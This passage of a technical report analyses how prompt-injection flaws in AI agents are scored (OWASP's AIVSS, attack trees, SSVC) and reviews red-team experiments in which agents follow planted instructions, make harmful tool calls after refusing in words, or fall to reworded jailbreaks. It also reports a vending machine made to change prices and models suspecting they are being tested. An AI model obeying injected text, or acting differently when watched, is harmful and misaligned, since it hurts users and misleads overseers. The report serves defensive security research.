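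Under FIRST's library rule, the maker of a mail assistant has to work out whether the assistant uses the vulnerable function and what an attacker could reach through it. The organisation that runs the assistant then adjusts the result for its own mailbox and permissions. NIST was never responsible for scoring each product, but without its second opinion, an error in the submitter's vector is more likely to pass unnoticed into both assessments.

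Some organisations will use AI to score flaws before they know where the affected model or framework will be used. At a July forum on AI-assisted discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone asks an AI model for a score without making it work through the criteria. He said models may do better when they judge each CVSS metric against its definition. That would help with a metric such as Privileges Required, but an AI model given only a framework's code still can't determine which products contain the framework or what those products are allowed to do.

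## Scoring methods that add agent capabilities to CVSS

AIVSS, OWASP's draft scoring system, raises a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score according to ten characteristics of the agent. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026, but OWASP does not appear to have released it by early December.

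### How AIVSS calculates a score

An assessor gives each factor a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the ten values together.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a database |
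| Language | Structured inputs only | Uses natural language to answer questions | Natural language directly drives plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Acts on broad information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely |
| Opacity | Complete records of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
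| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

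The formula is

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M,

where B is the CVSS score, F the sum of the factors, T the threat multiplier and M the mitigation factor. The gap between the CVSS score and 10 is the most that the agent's characteristics can add. Each multiplier has three allowed values:

| Multiplier | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.00 | Attackers are exploiting the flaw |
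| | 0.97 (default) | Someone has published a working exploit or detailed instructions |
| | 0.50 | Nobody has reported an exploit |
| Mitigation | 1.00 (default) | Defences are absent or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested |
| | 0.67 | Defences are effective, tested and consistently enforced |

Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. In a simple assistant with a factor sum of 2, the agent's characteristics add 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.97, so the score is 6.0. In an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, they add 3.64, and the score is 8.6.

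The second score would be 6.9 if nobody had reported an exploit and 8.8 if attackers were already using the flaw. OWASP scores a published exploit almost as high as an actual attack because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and other AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

For the prompt-injection weakness in the chat window, mail assistant and payment agent, plausible factor values, listed here in the order of the first table, give these results:

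| Product | Factor values | Sum | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Mail assistant | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Payment agent | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The payment agent has the most agent capabilities, but its score rises by only 0.1 because it was already near the top of the scale, while the score of the chat window, which can't act at all, rises by 1.2. AIVSS therefore adds little for agents where CVSS already records severe damage. It makes the most difference when CVSS rates a flaw as mild and the agent is powerful.

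### What the formula does to a ranking

Before mitigation, the formula equals (1 − k) × B + k × 10, where k is F/10 × T. This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, and the weight on 10 increases with the agent's capability. With a factor sum of 8 and the default threat multiplier, k is 0.776. Flaws with CVSS scores of 2.0 and 8.0 then score 8.2 and 9.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 6.0 points to about 1.3.

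OWASP's own examples, one scenario for each of ten types of agent risk, show the same compression. Under CVSS the scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS they run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The AIVSS scores would be less useful to a company deciding which of the ten to fix first.

Two flaws with the same factor values and multipliers keep their CVSS order, unless rounding makes them tie. The order can change when the factor values differ. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 gets an AIVSS score of 8.6, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 in an assistant with a factor sum of 2 gets 7.6. OWASP intends this, and tells organisations to set priorities by the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS one. Whether they should depends on whether the ten factors make attacks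 as much worse as the AIVSS scores indicate.

The formula can also give a score above 0 to an agent with no harmful flaw. If B is 0 and the factor sum is 6.5, the result is 6.3 (Medium). OWASP's report format allows a CVSS score of 0, so software could produce this result.

This affects OWASP's advice on repairs. If the agent's characteristics add far more to the total than the CVSS score does, OWASP recommends restricting the agent and warns that patching the flaw alone won't reduce the score much. That is true of the formula, but an attacker can't exploit a flaw that the developer has removed. An assessor should take a repaired flaw off the list instead of rescoring it with a lower B.

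Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is Medium. A company that repairs only High and Critical flaws would never repair these. The payment agent's score would fall from 10.0 to 6.7, only 0.4 above that of the unprotected chat window. This would be too low if a rare successful attack could still empty the company's account, and too high if the defence made the attack impossible, since under FIRST's rules a product that no attacker can exploit scores 0.

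OWASP explains the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation by arguing that no defence can remove all the risk that agents add. But the multiplier also reduces the CVSS part of the score, which OWASP describes elsewhere as a floor. Any flaw with a CVSS score above 6.7 scores below that floor once its mitigation counts as strong. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

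Earlier versions of AIVSS used a different formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of 48 threats to a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same sum, version 0.8 would give 9.3. The same threat is Medium under version 0.5 and Critical under version 0.8, so anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should state the version.

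### Capabilities that count more than once

OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors count the same access again. If the mail assistant gained a payment tool, its CVSS score would rise from 7.1 to 8.3. Its AIVSS score would be 9.1 if the factor sum stayed the same, and 9.2 if the tools factor also rose from 0.5 to 1.

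The double counting adds only 0.1 there because the CVSS score is already high. It adds more for milder flaws, where a full point on any factor raises a CVSS score of 5.0 by about 0.5 and a score of 2.0 by about 0.8. OWASP could defend the overlap by saying that the CVSS metrics measure the damage while the tools factor measures how many ways the agent can cause it, but the draft does not make that distinction.

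An AIVSS score can count the same human approval step three times. If the mail assistant's owner has to approve every message, User Interaction in CVSS becomes Active and the CVSS score falls from 7.1 to 7.0. In AIVSS, the autonomy factor also falls from 1 to 0, and the final score drops from 8.5 to 8.2. If the assessor also treats approval as partial mitigation, the final score falls to 6.8, which moves the flaw from High to Medium. The calculation doesn't include whether owners read what they approve unless the assessor tests it.

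AIVSS mostly follows FIRST's rules for extending CVSS, which forbid changes to the existing metrics and formulas. It takes a finished CVSS score as input and keeps the result between 0 and 10. Its report format stores the CVSS vector separately from the ten factors, so a reader can recover the original score.

OWASP's instruction about subsequent systems fits less well with FIRST's guidance. FIRST tells assessors to count only the outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, whereas OWASP asks them to consider every system the agent can reach. An assessor who follows OWASP could produce a CVSS vector that FIRST would consider too severe, even before adding any factors. It would be safer to score the vector under FIRST's rules alone and record the agent's wider access only in the factors.

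AIVSS also uses the CVSS severity bands, so a 7.1 is High in both systems. OWASP warns that the two scores are not directly comparable, but a dashboard that shows both in one column would hide the difference.

Harmful content that a user asks for scores 0.0 under CVSS. Adding agent factors to that zero would produce a score that reflects only the agent, so this content needs a different kind of extension. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a separate CVSS-style system for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give the user, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

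### What supports the equal weights

Each factor can add at most one point to the sum, so a lack of clear logs can count as much as the power to run a company's cloud servers. OWASP gives no reason for weighting the factors equally. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody has data, but they can produce odd results.

In OWASP's mildest example, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The assistant uses no tools, and the flaw's CVSS score is 2.1. The assistant gets the full value for six agent factors (language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification) and half for autonomy. The sum of 6.5 raises the score to 7.1 (High). The payment agent has the same factor sum, although it can take the company's money. Giving the assistant no memory and requiring approval for its actions would lower the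 score to 5.9, but removing tools would not change it because the tool factor is already 0.

OWASP recognises that some factors matter more for certain risks. One of its tables, which the formula does not use, lists autonomy, tools and language as the most important for tool misuse, and identity, opacity and non-determinism for agents whose actions nobody can trace.

The draft's appendix describes a survey of the project's contributors from December 2025. They ranked the ten types of risk by severity, and OWASP presents the result as a check on the framework from outside. It is weak support for the weights, for several reasons:

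- The contributors ranked risks, such as tool misuse, and not the ten factors in the formula.
- The people who answered had helped to write the framework, and the appendix does not say how many there were.
- OWASP concludes that autonomy, authorisation and connections to real systems mainly determine how severe a risk seems. If so, the factors for autonomy, tools and identity should probably count for more than the others.
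- The average rankings differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a reason for a weighted method, but the formula has no unequal weights. The averages could also be close because the contributors disagreed with one another.

The survey also conflicts with the rest of the draft. According to the main text, the ten risks are listed in order of severity as judged by experts. Manipulation of an agent's goals is last on that list, but it ranked near the top in the survey.

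OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. It tells organisations not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But the AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful. CVSS scores also come from a ranking by experts, so the decimals in an AIVSS score have no firmer basis than those in a CVSS score.

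### Scoring the whole path

Nagaraja and Bahsi deal with double counting by separating how easy an attack is from how much harm it does. They draw an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. They give each step the exploitability sub-score from CVSS 3.1, which runs up to 3.9, and count impact only once, at the goal. If the attacker can choose between steps, the score of the easiest one counts, and if the attacker needs all of them, the score of the hardest one does.

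In the healthcare case, an attacker uses prompt injection to change an assistant's medical guidance. The attacker can reach the model's input in five ways, including stealing a user's log-in and intercepting web traffic. The easiest way, taking over a user's computer, has an exploitability of 3.9, as does the injection itself. The impact on integrity adds 3.6, for a score of 7.5.

Defences change the values of individual steps:

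| Defence | Exploitability of the path | Score by their formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Guardrails on prompts only | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Stronger protection for all five routes | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Both | 1.6 | 5.3 |

Protecting only one of the five routes helps much less, because the attacker can take another. The table also shows a limit of the method, which gives guardrails no credit once the routes are well protected because it counts only the hardest necessary step. Two independent defences that each stopped 90% of attacks would together stop 99%, but the method would count only one of them. It is more accurate when the same trick defeats both defences.

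Many of the other paths also score 7.5, including attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks and the theft of patient records through a hijacked session. In each case the attacker can attack over a network without an account and seriously damage one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that paths with identical scores don't necessarily carry equivalent risks. They put more weight on how a score changes after a defence is added and on which step is weakest in the diagram.

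The attack-tree method also includes a rating from 1 to 4 for the cost of each defence. Keeping instructions and data in separate input fields is rated 1, while having a person approve high-impact actions is rated 4. AIVSS has no comparable rating. Better logs reduce the opacity factor in AIVSS but leave the attack-tree score unchanged, because they don't make any attack harder.

The numbers in the tree are less reliable than its structure. To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi reuse the values of a published CVE that resembles it. If none is close enough, they adapt the values of a looser match. They have not tested the paths on a working hospital assistant.

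### Agent skills that look mild under CVSS

A skill is an add-on package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, used language models to score skills from a public marketplace. They report a CVSS 4.0 score and a separate agent score, because a combined number would hide cases in which the two disagree. The agent score is

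(2I + 1.5D + 1.5A + 2R + 2C) / 2.7,

where each letter is a value from 0 to 3. I is how easily a user's text can change the skill's instructions, D is how sensitive its data is, A is how hard its actions are to undo, R is how far the harm can spread, and C is how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

Skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of 1.84, and those with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30, both of which are Low. Hossain and colleagues describe such skills as high under their own score, but applying the formula to the averages they report gives about 5.1 for both groups, which is Medium. The difference from CVSS is still large. It comes from dangers such as an instruction to send data out, which CVSS has no specific metric for.

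A score designed for agents can be lower than the CVSS score. On the public leaderboard, CVSS rated 164 skills High or Critical, while the agent score rated 48 that way. A skill that lets an agent control a Windows desktop scored 10.0 under CVSS and 8.0 under the agent score, partly because the harm would mostly stay within a team.

Hossain and colleagues chose the weights by hand, but unlike OWASP they explain them. D and A count for less because they overlap with the impact metrics in CVSS. To test the weights, they averaged the scores of skills that plant false memories, and got 6.65 with their own weights and 6.59 with equal ones. This is a lenient test, because a skill that scores about equally on everything gets nearly the same result under either set of weights. A skill with the maximum for D and A and zero for the rest would score 3.3 with their weights (Low) and 4.0 with equal ones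 (Medium).

The choice of language model affected the results much more. On a labelled set of skills, one model flagged 95% as vulnerable and had an average agent score of 5.06, while another flagged 35% and averaged 1.74. The models judged each skill from its text and code without running it.

The paper's best result is in detection. The system caught all 78 malicious skills in a test set. The text reports no false alarms on the 22 harmless ones, but one table gives a precision of 96%, which would mean about three. Either way, the test shows that a language model can recognise malicious skills, but not that a skill scored 8 causes more harm than one scored 5.

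### Decisions in place of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of this arithmetic. An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action. In CISA's version, the organisation considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether the flaw gives the attacker partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The four possible decisions range from Track, which means following the normal update schedule, to Act, which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

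Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw without either having to correct a published score. For example, the operator of the chat window could answer that the system hardly matters, while the operator of the payment agent could answer that it is essential. But CISA's questions don't mention autonomy or memory, and someone still has to choose which action follows from each combination of answers. Those choices serve the same purpose as the weights in a formula, but they are easier to inspect because a manager can read a branch of the decision tree and object to it.

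OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool based on a combined AIVSS-SSVC method, sorts risks into priority levels and lets an assessor mark a factor as present, absent or unsure. The AIVSS formula has no value for "unsure", so an assessor who doesn't know whether an agent keeps memories between sessions has to guess. A score of 0.5 would look like a finding that the agent keeps them only within a session.

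### What would test a scoring method

A worked example can show that people can apply a method and how its formula behaves, but not that the scores match real harm. Different methods also rate the same threats very differently. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated a set of threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, which is separate from AIVSS. The OWASP rating was higher in most cases, and six threats were Critical under OWASP but none were under CVSS. The comparison can't show which method was right, because nobody had measured the harm independently.

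To validate AIVSS, researchers would need to score many agents, then record which ones were later attacked and how large the losses were. They could check whether the ten factors predict those losses better than the CVSS score alone, and whether all ten are necessary. If autonomy and tools alone predicted the losses as well as all ten did, the other eight factors would only add work and room for error. Experiments that change one permission at a time could test individual weights sooner. Researchers would also need to check whether different assessors give the same agent the same values.

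Records of past failures could supply part of this evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, some of them research demonstrations, and sorts 451 of them by the OWASP categories of agent risk. Because 350 of those 451 fall into more than one category, it would be hard to tell how much each mechanism contributed to the harm. The categories describe how agents failed and are not meant as severity ratings. The registry also leaves out agents that had the same capabilities but never failed, so its records alone can't show whether a factor sum of 8 is more dangerous than a sum of 4.

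## Experiments that compare the same model in different deployments

To measure how much a deployment matters, researchers have to run the same model in at least two deployments and change as little else as possible. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents such a method, drawn from a study of 14 models. It isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the hostile text after seeing how the agent responds. Many published comparisons instead test the same model with different tasks, tools and attackers, so a gap between two scores can have several causes.

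A deployment can make a flaw easier to trigger, and it can make the result worse. Anthropic describes both effects for browser agents. An attacker can plant instructions in web pages, embedded documents, adverts and scripts, and can misuse the agent's ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In the earlier formula, the extra places to plant instructions raise r, the chance that hostile text reaches the model, and the extra actions raise a, the chance that a tool carries out the instruction, or the loss L. Most benchmarks report only the share of attacks that succeed, so a misleading summary and a stolen payroll file each count as one success.

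### The same request in a chat window and in an agent

BrowserART, a test suite that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, contains 100 harmful requests for browser agents. The underlying models generally refused such requests in a chat window. When the models ran as browser agents and people had reworded the requests to get past refusals, GPT-4o attempted 98 of them and o1-preview attempted 63.

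*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment, which kept the model and the requests the same and changed only the text around them. In the chat version, the model received its default system prompt and the request. The agent version added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 58% in the chat version to 3% in the agent version.

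The researchers also calculated a refusal score from the model's internal activity. Even when they fitted the score to the agent format, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one only about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore still distinguished many harmful requests from harmless ones, but its behavior seldom reflected the difference.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model may refuse a request in words but still make the tool call. In the worst case, a model made the tool call for 66% of the requests it refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by leading the model to make no call at all.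 The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the difference between what models say and what they do.

The surrounding software matters too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared four models on their own with the same models inside five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it in a loop. With plain harmful requests, one harness, STELLA, left compliance unchanged or slightly lower for all four models, and another, CACTUS, raised it a little. The differences were much larger under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request after seeing the model's reply:

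| Model | PAIR success against the model alone | PAIR success inside the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna looked equally safe when tested without a harness, but GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable in every harness than GPT-6-Luna was in its worst one.

In all four studies, the harmful request comes from the user, whereas a mail assistant's user is usually honest and the hostile text comes from a stranger. The studies are good evidence that refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to an agent, but they don't measure how much more often a mail assistant would follow a hidden instruction than a chatbot would follow the same words in a brochure.

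*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to the mail assistant's situation, because the danger is in what the agent reads. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one version of each task, the hazard was visible only on the pages the agent had to visit. In another, the pages were the same, but the user's instruction included an added sentence about the hazard. Across ten configurations of general-purpose models, that sentence cut the rate of harmful actions by 16.3 to 80.7 percentage points, leaving rates of 1.1% to 22.0%. Two agents built for computer use still acted harmfully in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases after the warning.

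The general-purpose models could evidently identify the actions as harmful when the prompt described the hazard, but they often failed to do so from the screen alone. A test that includes such a description can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a deployment without one.

### Direct and indirect injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for direct and indirect attacks. Both tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

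| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna to the card on 22 September 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the indirect figure for Sol from a blog's analysis of the card, which also implies that 4.20% of indirect attacks succeeded against Luna. OpenAI calls the improvement over the previous generation substantial. For Sol, these figures show about a quarter fewer successful indirect attacks, a far smaller improvement than Astra's.

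Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones against every model in the table, by a factor of about 20 for Astra and nearly 300 for GPT-6 Sol. The two kinds of test use different sentences and goals, so these ratios do not show how much more dangerous the same hostile sentence is in an email than in a chat message. A matched experiment would put the same instruction in the user's message in half the trials and in a retrieved document in the other half.

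OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the results partly reflect training against the same attacker used in the test. Results also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Two equally vulnerable deployments could therefore differ sixfold in measured vulnerability if their attackers differed this much in skill.

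### Coding, browsing and other tools

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a benchmark for indirect injection in agents. Its 97 tasks are divided among four simulated settings, which Promptfoo lists as an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. The agent encounters planted instructions while using tools to complete an ordinary task. AgentDojo can show that a model fails more often in one setting than in another, but the settings differ in their tasks, tools and attack goals. A gap between the banking and travel results, for example, wouldn't show that access to money had caused it.

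More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's behaviour and safety, have similar limits. The largest difference between deployments of one model is in VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at injection failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. All of these figures are for the model without Anthropic's additional safeguards. A graphical interface gives attackers more places to hide hostile text, but it also involves different tasks, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the tasks.

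Applying the formula 1 − (1 − q)^n to the average success rate, q, would exaggerate how much n repeated attempts help across a varied set of tasks, because attackers probably broke some scenarios quickly and never broke others. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 17.8%, an attacker would need only eight attempts to reach 79%, and 200 would make success almost certain.

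Anthropic now tests coding, computer use and browser use separately. Its later model Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to injection in all three settings. The Decoder reports that on a general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

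With no successes in 129 independent scenarios, the true rate for browsing in similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, so the difference between 0% and 2.0% doesn't establish that browsing is now the safer deployment. The results do suggest that a weak point in one generation of a model may not be one in the next, so a rating based on a model's test results needs a new test when the model changes.

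OpenAI's models have also scored differently depending on how tools connect to them. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 1.000 with connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services, and 0.910 with function calling, where a developer defines the tools. A developer who read only the connector score would have missed the 9% failure rate with function calling, which many custom agents use. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

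OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks in coding, computer use and general tool use. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure combines all three settings, so a customer who wants only a coding agent can't tell whether its risk is above or below the average.

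The attacks in that benchmark came from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. This makes the test more informative than most, because it also covers part of u, the chance that nobody stops or reverses the action in time. But the user was simulated, so the test doesn't measure how often a busy accountant would spot the same attack.

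Google and Meta have disclosed less. VentureBeat found no prompt-injection figures by type of deployment in Google's documents for Gemini 3, and reports that Meta tests its separate guardrail software on AgentDojo. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from the newer Gemini 4 generation.

### The same model in different agent frameworks

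A deployment also includes the framework that runs the agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) ran each of three models in two frameworks and measured how often indirect attacks succeeded. The tasks included legal work, and the attackers' goals included redirecting confidential emails and damaging court filings.

| Model | Framework from the model's developer | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
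| GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 12.5% |

Changing the framework moved the result by three points at most, while changing the model moved it by more than 50. This seems to conflict with the science-agent results, where changing only the harness could move the success rate for GPT-5.6-Luna from 28% to 66%. The reason may be that general-purpose frameworks can give a model much the same tools and tasks, whereas a specialised science agent may add instructions that change how the model treats a request. The attacks also differed, so neither result shows how much frameworks matter in general.

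A low score in such a test doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attack. Attacks on OSS-120B, an open-weight model, succeeded only 30.9% of the time despite its weaker safety training, because its limited capacity for long texts made it miss some of the planted instructions. In the *SEAM* experiments, proprietary models rarely carried out the harmful action but also left much of the harmless work undone. A company that gave either kind of model a larger memory or better tools might make it both more useful and easier to attack.

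### Changing an answer and changing a system

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) separates attacks that change the agent's answer from attacks that change the state of an application. Researchers tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. They first tried each planted instruction as written, then allowed an automated attacker to revise it, up to a total of 64 attempts. These are the results for four of the models:

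| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The original attacks made GPT-5.5 look about four times safer than Sonnet 5, but it was about twice as vulnerable to the revised attacks. An attack written for one agent may fail against another because of its wording, and a fixed test counts that failure as resistance. Comparisons between deployments have the same problem, because an attack that works in a web page may need different wording in a code comment. Using identical text in both can underestimate the danger in one of them.

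The last two columns come closest to connecting the chance of success with its consequences. Sonnet 5 was about five times as likely to give a false answer as to make an unwanted change. If those rates held in use, unwanted changes would cause more expected harm than false answers only if each change did more than about five times as much harm as a false answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the threshold would be only about 1.2 times. Removing an agent's ability to make changes would therefore prevent much more harm with one model than with the other, even if both agents started with identical permissions.

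But the experiment changed the attacker's goal while keeping the agents' permissions the same, so it can't show whether removing an agent's ability to make changes would make it more or less likely to give a false answer. The researchers also didn't put a value on the damage, so all changes to an application count equally.

### Recorded tasks and simulated tools

For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal assistants, and chose places in them where an outsider could plausibly have planted text. Its automated attacker wrote an instruction for each place, and the model under test continued the run from there. An attack succeeded if the model accomplished the attacker's goal in a single turn. This setup makes the experiment repeatable, but it doesn't count attacks that need more than one turn.

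This method starts with the hostile text already in front of the model, which sets r to 1 in the earlier formula. A different model might never have opened the malicious page, or might have behaved oddly when it inherited another model's half-finished work. The report mentions the problem of inherited work and adds that the attacker had trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. The single-turn limit also excludes attacks that build up over several steps, where an agent with more tools may give the attacker more opportunities.

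Simulated tools limit the evidence about consequences even more. A simulated bank may accept every payment, while a real one might block an unusual payee. A simulation can also hide damage, such as an unpaid supplier or a week of staff time lost to restoring files. In one of the few tests on a working system, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing its prices and cancelling other customers' orders, according to The Decoder. The test shows that injected text can have real effects through an ordinary product, but a single machine is little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

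Models may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. OpenAI reran real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation and searched the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected they were being evaluated. It found such signs in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. These were not injection tests, but the same suspicion could make hijacked payments seem rarer in a simulation than they would be in a real accounts department.

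### Few experiments vary permissions alone

None of these experiments keeps the model, task and attack the same while changing only what the model's credentials allow. Such experiments seem to be rare, although they would be the most direct test of how severity depends on deployment. Without them, specialists rely on judgement. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk" and an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments a "high-impact target". This agrees with the reasoning about permissions earlier in the report, but Sewani did not measure the difference. FrontierBreach comes closer to measuring consequences because it tests for serious outcomes such as data theft and ransomware, but a benchmark would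 also have to change an agent's permissions to show how much of the damage depended on them.

Removing a tool, the obvious way to run the missing experiment, would take away the model's ability to use it and also delete the tool's description from the model's input. *Tool Specifications Matter* found that such descriptions can change a model's behaviour by themselves. If successful attacks became rarer, researchers wouldn't know whether the model had become harder to hijack or had only lost the means to carry out the attacks.

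Researchers could avoid this by keeping the tool and its description the same and changing only what the system does when the model calls it. For example, a mail assistant could have the same "send" tool in every trial, while the mail server delivers to anyone, only to approved recipients, or to nobody. The model would see the same text in all three conditions until it first tried to send. Any difference in stolen mail after that attempt would then come from the server's permissions and chance. If the server returned an error, the assistant might look for another way to send the message, so researchers would need to record the first attempt and the final outcome separately.

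If 8% of attacks succeeded with full permissions and 4% with restricted ones, the experiment would need about 550 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to record what the attacker obtained, such as the number of messages stolen or the amount paid, because a restriction could cut the loss from £10,000 to £100 without changing the success rate.

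## Experiments on restrictions and human approval

FIRST leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence a restriction needs before it lowers a score. Researchers have switched individual defences on and off in otherwise similar tests, and the results help with that decision.

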